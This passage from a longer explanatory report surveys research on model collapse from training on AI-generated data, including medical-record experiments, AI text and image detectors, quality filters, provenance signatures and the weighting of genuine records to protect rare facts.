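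Real models differ from this calculation in two ways. They generalise, so they can sometimes reconstruct a missing case from similar ones. They also usually generate text with settings that favour probable words. At a "temperature" of 0.7, a common setting, the program raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results. If only two words are possible and one has a probability of one in 1,000, that probability drops to about one in 19,000. Rare cases can therefore disappear much faster than they would by chance alone.

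### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

A 2024 *Nature* article by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this concern widely known. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses the tail (the many cases that each appear rarely), from late collapse, in which its output hardly resembles the original data. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) summarises the three causes they gave: limited samples miss rare events, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure has its own biases. The table above includes only the first cause.

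Other researchers have used "model collapse" to mean different things. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern a model's average error, which may rise a little, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. The other five are a loss of overall variety, the blurring or disappearance of whole groups of data, the disappearance of rare cases (the tail), the appearance of things that were never in the data, and a change in how much a model improves with more data.

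Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while others saw it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

In a rare domain, losing the rare cases matters most, and average error is a poor way to detect that loss. If a model misses a finding that occurs once in 1,000 reports but gets every other report right, it is still right 99.9% of the time.

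### Does keeping the real data help?

In many early experiments, researchers trained each new model only on the output of the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the generated data to the existing data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model generate a new set of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error rose over successive rounds, and faster at a low sampling temperature. When the researchers kept all the stories, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about the variety of human writing.

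Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is *E*, the expected error after *n* rounds of replacement is *E* × *n*. If the data accumulate, it is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds about 1.64 × *E*. The tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the accumulated data, so its random errors move the model a tenth as far and add only a hundredth as much squared error. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original with replacement, but only 1.55 times with accumulation.

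Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Ott puts this share at 0.1%, while Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) put it at 1% in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Kang and colleagues point out that the theory relies on simplified models, and that the language experiment behind the 1% figure used a model with only 124 million parameters.

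The two results can be reconciled because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data still reduces it. An error that never exceeds 1.64 times the original is limited but still higher than the original.

Schaeffer and colleagues agree with the optimists about average error, which is unsurprising, since two of them also worked on the accumulation experiments. They argue that the alarming results depend on unrealistic conditions, because developers don't delete existing online data after training a model. They also calculated that the time it takes for repeated sampling to leave only one outcome grows in proportion to the number of samples. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing any effect.

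A rare case can disappear much sooner, because its survival depends on how many times it appears in each round, not on the total sample size. By the arithmetic in the table, a case expected ten times per round will probably be gone after thirty rounds, whether each round has a thousand samples or a trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare cases, but consider it unclear how many and how quickly. They knew of no work connecting this loss to whether data accumulate.

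Some evidence suggests that accumulation protects common features better than rare ones. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of celebrities' faces, the accumulated data preserved major differences, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems improved at some skills it already had, such as problems about money, but got worse at some weak ones, such as algebra. The researchers avoided this problem by generating exercises aimed at the model's weaknesses and having a stronger model check the answers. However, their experiment tested skills rather than knowledge of rare facts.

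On the web, many models learn from one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, proved for several kinds of statistical model that errors stay under control if every model in such a network learns, directly or through others, from a reliable source. A model that has a reliable source can still collapse if it also learns from another model that has been learning only from itself. The proof assumes that the reliable sources represent what the models are supposed to learn, so an archive with no photographs of peachicks would not count as a reliable source on peachicks.

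### A single round of training

Kang and colleagues tested how generated text affects models in one round of pretraining. They trained more than 1,000 language models of up to three billion parameters on different mixtures of web pages and generated text, using up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the generated text was web pages that a language model had rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers. The rest was "textbooks" that the model wrote from a few keywords or an outline.

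Rewritten text used alone was about as good as ordinary web pages. When there was plenty of training data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web pages reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Models trained only on textbooks did notably worse than models trained on web pages. A mixture with two-thirds textbooks was also worse, but one with one-third textbooks was better than web pages alone once training exceeded about 20 billion tokens.

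The difference may come from the source of the information. A rewritten page about a breeder's peachicks is still about those peachicks, whereas a generated textbook chapter contains only what the model already knew or made up. If so, rewriting should preserve rare facts better, although it can distort them, as it did with some news articles.

Kang and colleagues found good evidence against the idea that any generated text ruins a model, but they did not test whether models forget rare cases. They measured the average error on 15 collections of English text, which would hardly change if a model forgot a rare disease, and they did not examine specialised tasks or repeated rounds of training. The generated text did use a slightly narrower range of words than the web pages.

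### Medical records over four generations

The most detailed study of rare cases comes from medicine. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) generated more than 800,000 synthetic texts and images. They trained a first model on real records, then four further generations, each only on the output of the one before. Each new model started from the same general-purpose model, so any decline had to come from the data.

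In the largest experiment, GPT-2 learned from 216,307 chest X-ray reports. The vocabulary of its reports shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports, which mostly mentioned pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart.

The number of distinct words can also rise while specialist terms become rarer. When the larger Qwen3-8B was trained on 1,000 eye-clinic records, its vocabulary more than tripled, but much of the increase was irrelevant text, and terms for distinguishing types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

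He and colleagues then tested whether real images would prevent the decline. They trained each generation of a model that writes X-ray reports on the same 9,781 real images, paired with reports written by the previous generation. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a dangerous condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The average detection rate for five dangerous conditions fell from 80% to 8%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the model became more dangerous mainly by omitting real findings.

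This model generated its reports by searching for the most probable text instead of drawing words at random. With this method, a type of report that makes up most of the training data can make up nearly all of the output. If most reports are normal, each generation of the model trains on a larger share of normal reports than the one before. The decline is therefore partly due to how the researchers generated the reports.

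The paper's figures for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, are inconsistent. In one analysis, its detection rate fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the last model reported it in 95.2% of images but also classified 95.2% of images as normal. The keyword search for dangerous conditions could be responsible, because it checked for a negation only in the 30 characters before each term. In a typical phrase like "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" is too far away, so the search would count a pneumothorax. The paper also gives two figures for the decline in an overall safety score, 55% and 70%. The scores it lists, 0.843 and 0.381, correspond to 55%.

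Generated X-ray images lost variety too. Signs of pneumonia became rarer, while common conditions such as an enlarged heart remained fairly stable, and the share of male patients rose from 53% to about 70%. In a separate test, adding 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve a program that diagnoses X-rays, which suggests that generated scans may not make up for a shortage of real ones.

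Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until they were acceptable, without knowing which model had written each one. The summaries covered 25 patients, with one version from each of four successive models. The physicians had to change 56.8% of the text from the first model, 65.4% from the second and an average of 87.6% from the last two, and agreement between them was good. But hospitals would probably not have used any of these models, because even the first, which had learned only from real summaries, produced text that was more than half rewritten.

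### Three ways to slow the loss

Using GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per generation, He and colleagues compared three remedies: adding real reports, generating more synthetic ones, and filtering both kinds. The filter kept the generated reports most similar to real ones and the most unusual real reports.

The table shows the perplexity of the fourth-generation models on real reports. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model that scores 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. The original model scored about 5.4.

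| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| Generated reports only | 211.5 |
| Generated reports only, increasing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

By this measure, even 25% real reports prevented most of the damage. Generating more reports did not help. He et al. conclude that it made matters worse, but the 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209, so the difference between the first two rows may be due to chance.

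Real reports helped much less with variety. With 25% real reports, the last model used only 43 different words, compared with 62 for the model that had seen none. Filtering raised the count to 93, but the original model had used thousands. The paper gives inconsistent results for the same mixture, so these counts may not be strictly comparable. Still, a model can predict real reports fairly well while writing almost nothing but the most common phrases. If other models are trained on its output, they won't learn the rare findings from it.

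For images, a filtered mixture with 25% real X-rays came close in quality to an unfiltered mixture with 50%. Using 75% real images gave the most consistent protection. Adding more generated images barely improved quality, and the share of male patients rose to 74.2%.

### How close is this to a real hospital?

No hospital replaces all its records with AI-written ones four times in a row. New patients arrive, old reports stay on file, and doctors are supposed to correct what an AI drafts. He and colleagues acknowledge that they studied an accelerated process and that real contamination may be more gradual. GPT-2 is also very weak by current standards, although the model that described X-rays and the one that learned from eye-clinic records were much larger.

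The basic mechanism is still plausible. He and colleagues cite a figure of 31.5% for the share of American hospitals that had deployed generative AI, and AI-written text can stay in a patient's record for years. A hurried doctor may notice an invented fracture but miss the omission of a small pneumothorax from the draft. If the doctor signs the report, it looks human-written to anyone who later collects training data.

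The experiments with 25% to 75% real reports are closer to practice than the purely synthetic ones, but they omit doctors' corrections. A more realistic test would be to train a model on AI drafts that doctors had checked under normal time pressure, then count the findings the model missed that a later scan confirmed. If the doctors restored most of the findings missing from the drafts, repeated training might do little harm.

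### When there is little real data to keep

Keeping the real data protects a rare case only if the data contain it. Suppose one in 5,000 reports describes a certain disease, and a developer trains each model on 5,000 reports, of which 25% are real. The probability that none of the 1,250 real reports describes the disease is

(1 − 1/5,000)<sup>1,250</sup> ≈ 78%.

With 75% real reports, it is still 47%. He and colleagues drew new real reports in every generation, so a disease missing from one generation could return in the next. A developer with a large archive can do the same, but for a disease with twelve published case reports, there may be no unused reports left to draw.

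Even if developers never delete a genuine record, generated documents on other subjects can dilute it until a model no longer learns from it.

Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading AI companies have large collections of text from before AI writing became common. These are useful for learning about medieval wars, but not about a disease first described last year or a species discovered last month. They are also less useful for a small language that never had much text online.

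### Losing a fact and learning a false one

A model can learn a specific falsehood, such as that peachicks are blue, in one round of training, but gradually losing a rare case usually takes several. This loss can happen without any false documents, so removing fakes would not stop it.

The two can reinforce each other, though. Suppose a model learns from fifteen captions, of which eleven describe a baby peacock as blue and four as brown. It writes fifteen new captions, choosing the colour at random in those proportions. The next model learns only from these new captions, and the process repeats. Eventually, only one colour will be left. The expected proportions stay the same each round, so the probability that the last colour is blue equals its original share, 73%. In the other 27% of cases, the fake blue captions disappear.

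## Can filters remove fakes and keep rare genuine records?

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pages about peachicks, of which 900 are fabricated and 100 are genuine. A detector that catches 95% of the fakes and removes 5% of the genuine pages leaves 45 fakes and 95 genuine pages, so 32% of the remaining pages are fake. If it catches only 80% of the fakes, 180 remain, and they make up 65% of the remaining pages.

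If a detector catches a share *c* of the fakes and wrongly removes a share *w* of the genuine pages, the local fake share afterwards is

*f*(1 − *c*) / (*f*(1 − *c*) + *g*(1 − *w*)).

To bring the share down to 10% in this example, with *w* still at 5%, the detector would have to catch 98.8% of the fakes.

Real detectors wrongly remove some kinds of genuine pages more often than others. Suppose 20 of the 100 genuine pages come from breeders writing in a second language, and the detector removes half of these but only 5% of the other 80. That leaves 86 genuine pages, and the fake share rises only from 32% to 34%. This small rise barely reflects the loss, because the ten second-language pages removed may include the only description of a chick's second month. With a million genuine pages about a dog breed, the same detector could wrongly remove 50,000 without much harm.

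### Text detectors

The best commercial detectors now rarely mistake human English prose for AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and on new texts from three recent models, and neither detector made a mistake. With 200 human texts, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 1.5%. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram 4.1 averaged about 97.5% accuracy across the three kinds of text the researchers scored it on.

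Detectors can miss most of the text a new model writes. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained their own detectors and set each to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on a version's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions usually caught more than 85% of a newer version's rewrites, but only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The detector Pangram (version 3.3.2) flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

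Detectors trained on text from newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A training corpus contains AI text from several years, so its developer needs a detector that recognises all of it. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 versions. Running 23 detectors side by side caught nearly everything but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

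Detectors differ widely in how often they mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI text. In an often-cited 2023 test, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) cautions that this result may not apply to current systems. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors, not including Pangram or GPTZero, on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector, Binoculars, flagged almost none of them, and another flagged all of them. Professional human editing raised the false alarm rate for some detectors and lowered it for others, although the writers and content stayed the same.

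Detectors do worse in small languages. Macko and Kopal (2025), in *CEAID*, describe existing detectors as almost unusable outside English. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five popular free detectors on Kazakh, a language that Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin don't list as supported. The worst flagged 81.4% of human passages. After Ozaman adjusted their thresholds to flag about 1% of human text, none caught more than 1.3% of machine text. A new detector built for Kazakh caught 85.2% of text from the models it was trained on while flagging 0.9% of human passages, but it caught only 61.3% of text from two models made for Kazakh.

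Detectors are also less reliable on short texts, which matters for picture captions because most are under 50 words. One detector that Ozaman trained wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length but 24.4% when given only their first 50 words. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single threshold produces very different false alarm rates for different kinds of text, so a developer would need to test a detector on genuine pages about the subject in question. With 100 such pages, a measured rate of 5% would be imprecise because it would be based on only five mistakes.

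A detector can be good enough for estimating how much of the web is AI-written and still be unreliable for filtering it. False positives and false negatives can partly cancel out in a total, but filtering depends on classifying each page correctly. When Bestvater and colleagues compared Open Pangram with Pangram's commercial version on 62,370 pages, the two agreed on 96%. Most of the pages were human-written, so two detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement.

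### Image detectors

Image detectors do much worse on fakes that have circulated online. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten specialised detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures, found mostly through news reports and fact-checks, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. On average, the detectors caught 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. One detector's accuracy, with fakes and photographs weighted equally, fell from an average of 95% on eight older tests to 61% on this one.

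General-purpose AI models did better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. Part of the advantage came from knowledge of events. Another model, Kimi K3, rejected a picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly because the real sign had survived the fire. On an obscure subject, a model may lack such knowledge.

Small edits were hardest to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of the edited pictures. In 17 of these 20 pairs, most of the 24 systems tested accepted both versions. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) also found that a detector did worse on partly edited pictures than on fully generated ones.

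*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) shows why copying makes detection harder. Many image generators compose a picture in compressed form, then use a program called a decoder to turn it into pixels. Compressing and decoding the picture again barely changes it, while a photograph changes more. A test for this trace caught 94% to 100% of pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the generator's exact decoder, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With a nearly identical decoder, it caught only 7% to 42%. Reposting a picture often resizes and re-saves it. Resizing a picture once and saving it again as a JPEG lowered the performance of detectors trained to look for the same trace by 19 to 27 percentage points, as did a mild blur.

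High scores on older tests can be misleading. In Chameleon, a widely used collection of pictures from the web, Pandey found that every real image was 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated ones was. A program could pass this test by measuring the width.

### Published error rates applied to the example

The table shows how many of the 900 fakes and 100 genuine pages would remain at some of these error rates. It assumes that the rates also hold for the subject in question, which nobody has tested. The first two rows also assume that Muse-Glimmer wrote all the fakes.

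| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine pages removed | Fakes left | Genuine pages left | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors side by side (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 98.6% | 11.9% | 13 | 88 | 13% |
| One detector for all versions (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 66.2% | 0.8% | 304 | 99 | 75% |
| New Kazakh detector, familiar models (Ozaman) | 85.2% | 0.9% | 133 | 99 | 57% |
| Worst free detector on Kazakh (Ozaman) | 52.2% | 81.4% | 430 | 19 | 96% |
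| Average of ten image detectors (Yu and colleagues) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 651 | 88 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash on images (Yu and colleagues) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 360 | 98 | 79% |

The method with the best result would wrongly flag one author in eight, so a scientific journal could hardly use it. When 90% of the pages are fake, losing 12 genuine ones may be worth it, unless they are the only ones of their kind. The free detector that performs worst on Kazakh raises the collection's share of fakes, because it removes a larger share of the genuine pages than of the fake ones.

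### Why AI authorship is not falsehood

The rewritten abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment described real research. A filter that removed them all would score 100% as a detector, but it would delete accounts of genuine findings. Such a filter could also remove an accurate page about peachicks if a breeder used a chatbot to correct its grammar.

Detectors also differ in how much AI editing a text can have before they flag it. The tests in *Frontier models need only one text* counted a human text as AI prose after any revision by a language model, even though a typical light edit changed only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) warns that detectors can mistake lightly polished human writing for fully generated text. In *AI-written admissions essays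 are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold under a stricter setting, in which the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted less confident ones.

An AI detector also cannot catch human inventions, such as the silver mine at Kashin, or a false date on a genuine photograph. Yu and colleagues deliberately left such photographs out of their collection of fakes. If people wrote 300 of the 900 fabricated pages and AI polished 50 of the 100 genuine ones, a perfect detector that removed every page with AI text would leave 300 fakes and 50 genuine pages. The share of fakes would fall only from 90% to 86%.

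A detector's decisions are also hard to check. A plagiarism checker can show the copied text, whereas an AI detector returns only a verdict and a score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. To find falsehoods, a program has to compare claims with known facts, as the knowledge-graph screening of medical answers does, but rare fields have few recorded facts.

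### Quality filters and unusual text

Most developers already filter web text for quality, usually without checking who wrote it or whether it is true. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a typical process. A program first discards pages it does not recognise as English. Simple rules then remove pages with too much repetition or fewer than two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "with". These and similar rules kept 13% of a sample from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier reduced this to 2.1%.

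Developers train a quality classifier on a small set of texts they consider good, and it scores each page by how closely it resembles them. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that such filters are most useful for removing bad text in bulk, and that very small selections of top-scoring text lack diversity. A breeder's page with abbreviations and spelling mistakes may resemble the training texts less than a fluent AI article about blue peachicks does. If a filter kept 30% of 900 fabricated pages and 10% of 100 genuine ones, 270 of the remaining 280 pages, or 96%, would be fake.

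Some filters also penalise unusual words. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes one that removes badly scanned documents by checking how common their words are in a very large collection of text. Latin species names and medieval place names lower a page's score, but probably don't often get it removed. Because the filter ignores word order, it would do little against "vegetative electron microscopy", which consists of three real words.

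The best evidence that quality filters discard authentic text concerns dialects, not rare subjects. In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues found that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 16 filters in *Data Caricatures* and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream American English than African American Language. They identified African American Language in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, but in only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps the most educational pages. The exact size of this 200-fold difference is uncertain, because the corpora also differ in other ways and native speakers found no features of the dialect in more than half of the identified texts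 they checked.

Nobody appears to have counted how many genuine pages on a rare subject remain after each filtering step. This would be fairly easy to do with an open corpus, by running the published filters on a few hundred pages that an expert has already sorted.

Developers with enough computing power can skip filtering. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters had the lowest average error when trained on the unfiltered sample. The researchers concede that false text could be harmful if it looks high-quality, but they found little of it in Common Crawl. However, their copy of the archive ends before 2023, so it contains hardly any text from ChatGPT. The average error also would not show whether a model had learned a particular fact, such as the colour of peachicks.

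### Keeping only older material

A developer could avoid most AI fakes by using only material from before generative AI became popular. This should work well for the appearance of peachicks, because the birds haven't changed and the known fakes are recent. Suppose 10 of the 900 fakes and 60 of the 100 genuine pages date from before the cut-off. The fake share would fall from 90% to 14%.

But Bestvater and colleagues found that most web pages carry no publication date in their code. A web archive can prove that a page existed by a certain day, but only if it had saved a copy by then. Pictures would need a slightly earlier cut-off than text, because image generators were in public use before ChatGPT.

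Text written before ChatGPT can also be bad. Ozaman collected Kazakh passages from that period, removed many defective ones, and checked 52 of the rest by hand. Only 33 were sound. Twelve were broken or cut off, five read like machine translations, and two were boilerplate or partly in Russian. A filter that keeps only text from before ChatGPT would also keep Zhemao's invented history of Russia and most of the faulty gene papers.

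The greatest cost is the loss of everything new, including any recent change in where a bird lives, and that cost grows every year.

### Signatures and watermarks

A provenance signature instead helps establish where a genuine file came from. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how a picture was made and changed, and later tampering with that record is detectable. Ordinary photo metadata, such as the camera model and exposure time, is by contrast easy to fake.

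Few wildlife photographs have such signatures. According to a participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, recent Google Pixel phones and expensive Samsung phones add them, but few dedicated cameras do. iNaturalist removes the signature from uploaded pictures, so only the photographer's own copy still has it. If 10 of the 100 genuine peachick photographs had signatures, a developer who accepted only signed camera pictures would reject the other 90.

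A camera's signature also doesn't guarantee that every detail in a picture is real. In *AI edited vs AI generated images*, a volunteer who identifies lizards reports stripes that the local species don't have, always in poor pictures from recent Samsung Galaxy phones. The volunteer suspects that the phones' automatic image processing adds them. If that is right, a phone could correctly sign a picture of a lizard with invented stripes.

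Watermarks identify AI pictures rather than genuine ones. Google embeds an invisible watermark, SynthID, in pictures from its AI tools, and anyone can ask Gemini to check for it. Its presence shows that someone used Google's AI, but not whether the AI generated the whole animal or only removed a twig from a real photo. Visible watermarks are easy to remove. Yu and colleagues describe a fake train picture that GPT-5.6 rejected because it had a watermark from the video generator Sora. After they cropped out the watermark, the model accepted the picture as plausible news footage.

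A missing mark therefore means very little. People can also run image generators that add no watermark, and human hoaxers don't need one.

### Expert review

A specialist could read every page about a rare subject, though not the whole web. At five minutes per page, checking all 1,000 pages about peachicks would take about 83 hours. The specialist can also use evidence from outside the page, as iNaturalist volunteers do when they check whether the season and habitat fit the species and whether the observer's other records make sense.

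The two large wildlife databases have written rules for such reviews. eBird and the Macaulay Library allow cropping, ordinary exposure and colour adjustments, and moderate sharpening. They prohibit generated images, AI "enhancement" and removing anything around the bird, even a branch in front of it. iNaturalist has similar rules but is more tolerant of AI noise reduction, which eBird allows only at very low levels. iNaturalist also accepts smartphones' automatic enhancements unless they have clearly made the picture inaccurate.

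eBird and iNaturalist both treat edited pictures more leniently than generated ones. eBird reviewers label a real but excessively edited picture "Over-edited", and it stays public. They label a mostly generated one "Artificial", which hides it from everyone except the contributor and staff. On iNaturalist, users flag generated pictures, which hides them, but vote on whether an edited picture is accurate. A program that collects public pictures without their labels could still pick up edited ones from either database.

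A database's grades can also mislead a developer who uses them for a purpose they weren't designed for. iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment* explains that a captive animal does not count as a verifiable observation, so it cannot reach the top category, "Research Grade". That rule makes sense for mapping wild birds, but a developer who collected only Research Grade pictures would miss every photograph of a peachick in a breeder's yard.

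People make mistakes about unusual records too. In Pavão's experiment, untrained participants mistook about 44% of the real portraits for AI images. In *AI-generated images and their impact on birding*, Menzie recalls commenters accusing photographers of faking pictures of the Rufous-crested Coquette, a real hummingbird with extravagant plumage. Specialists should do better, but a rare subject may have only a few.

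Automatic filters still need expert judgement. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed a filter that prevented collapse in simple statistical distributions, but it first needed samples already labelled good or bad. For peachicks, someone who knows the birds would have to provide those labels.

### Filters for invented, altered and copied material

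Copies are the easiest fabrications to reduce. The Common Pile treats two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. Suppose 600 of the 900 fake pages are copies of one article about blue peachicks. Removing the duplicates leaves 301 fakes and 100 genuine pages, so 75% are fake. The detector described earlier, which catches 95% of fakes, would then reduce that share to 14%, compared with 32% without deduplication. Deduplication would miss reworded copies and leave one copy of the false article for the detector or an expert to find.

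For records invented by AI, a date cut-off is the best first filter if the subject is old and stable. For newer subjects, a developer could use watermarks and detectors to choose which pages an expert should check first, instead of deleting them automatically. Records invented by people need an expert from the start, who will often have to consult the original sources.

Altered records are the hardest to filter, because most of the picture is real and detectors usually miss small edits. The most reliable check is to compare the picture with the photographer's original file, but developers who collect pictures from the web rarely have it. People who run a database can ask contributors for the original. eBird, for example, tells contributors to upload a blurry original instead of an artificially sharpened version, to avoid later doubt about which feathers are real.

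## Can weighting and labels protect the genuine records?

If filters leave some fakes in a corpus, a developer can still make the genuine documents count for more. This is weighting: the training program either repeats a document or multiplies its effect on the model's parameters. If each genuine document counts *w* times, the genuine share of the material on a subject is

*wg* / (*wg* + *f*).

With 100 genuine and 900 fabricated pages about peachicks, the genuine share is 10% without weighting and 400/1,300, or 31%, with *w* = 4. The two sides are equal when *w* = *f*/*g*, which is 9 here, and a genuine share of 90% would require a weight of 81. If the fabricated pages contradict each other, a lower weight is enough to give the genuine version more total weight than any single false version. For example, if the most common false version appears on 300 of the 900 pages, any weight above 3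 is enough, as long as the genuine pages agree.

The formula works only if the developer knows which pages are genuine. The detector that catches 95% of the fakes lets through 95 genuine pages and 45 fakes. If the developer gives each page that passes a weight of nine and each flagged page a weight of one, genuine pages make up only 41% of the weighted total, because the 45 fakes also get a weight of nine. Deleting the flagged pages would raise the genuine share to 68%, but it would lose five genuine pages that weighting keeps.

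Weighting therefore makes more sense with a list of verified pages, but a short list needs a large weight. If an expert has verified only 30 of the 100 genuine pages, each of the 30 has to count about 28 times for the genuine pages to match 900 fakes.

### How many repeats help?

A model gains less each time it trains on the same text, and eventually it memorises the wording instead of learning anything that applies elsewhere. The best-known measurements come from Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who repeated entire training corpora in 2023. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found up to about four passes nearly as good as new text, with worthwhile gains until about 16 passes and no further gains by 40.

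A developer who wants to protect a rare subject would repeat only a tiny part of the corpus. Sedova and colleagues tested a closer case by mixing a limited amount of German, French, Swahili or specialised text with plenty of other web text. In more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, the best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20. The constant supply of fresh text apparently delayed the harm from repetition.

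They describe the fading benefit with a formula. Training *r* times on a collection is worth as much as training once on

1 + *k*(1 − e<sup>−(*r* − 1)/*k*</sup>)

collections of the same size, where *k* has to be measured. If *k* were 10, nine passes would be worth 6.5 collections, and 28 passes would be worth 10.3. No number of passes would be worth more than 11.

Other recent experiments found lower limits. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, kept the total amount of training text fixed for each model size, so every repeat displaced web text. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, made the scarce text 80% of the training material and trained for longer when they repeated it more.

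| Study | Repeated text | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | Scarce languages and specialised text | Up to 15–20 |
| Li and colleagues | Wikipedia, medical text | 3–4 |
| Li and colleagues | Computer code | 4–5 |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics | 5–6 |
| Wang and Kanamori | Biomedical text, 200 million parameters | 11 |
| Wang and Kanamori | Biomedical text, 520 million parameters | 8 |
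| Wang and Kanamori | Court decisions, both model sizes | 12 |

Larger models tolerated fewer repeats when the amount of training text stayed the same, but slightly more when Li and colleagues increased the text in proportion to model size. Their results also suggest that more predictable text can be repeated more. Medical text tolerated the least repetition, so repeating genuine records will probably work less well for rare diseases.

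A weight of 9 is within the range of useful repetition in some experiments and beyond it in others, and a weight of 28 exceeds all the best values in the table. But these experiments contained no deliberate fakes, and they measured how well a model predicted new text from the same field. A ninth repeat of a genuine page might still shift a model's answer from "blue" to "brown" even if it no longer improves those predictions, though nobody appears to have tested this.

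Heavy repetition can also damage the rest of the model. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, devoted 10% of training to repeated documents. In the worst case, with each document repeated more than 100 times, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repeats using 67% as much computing power. A rare subject takes up much less than 10% of training. Nine passes over 100 pages come to 900 documents, less than a millionth of a corpus of a billion documents, so the damage to other subjects would probably be negligible.

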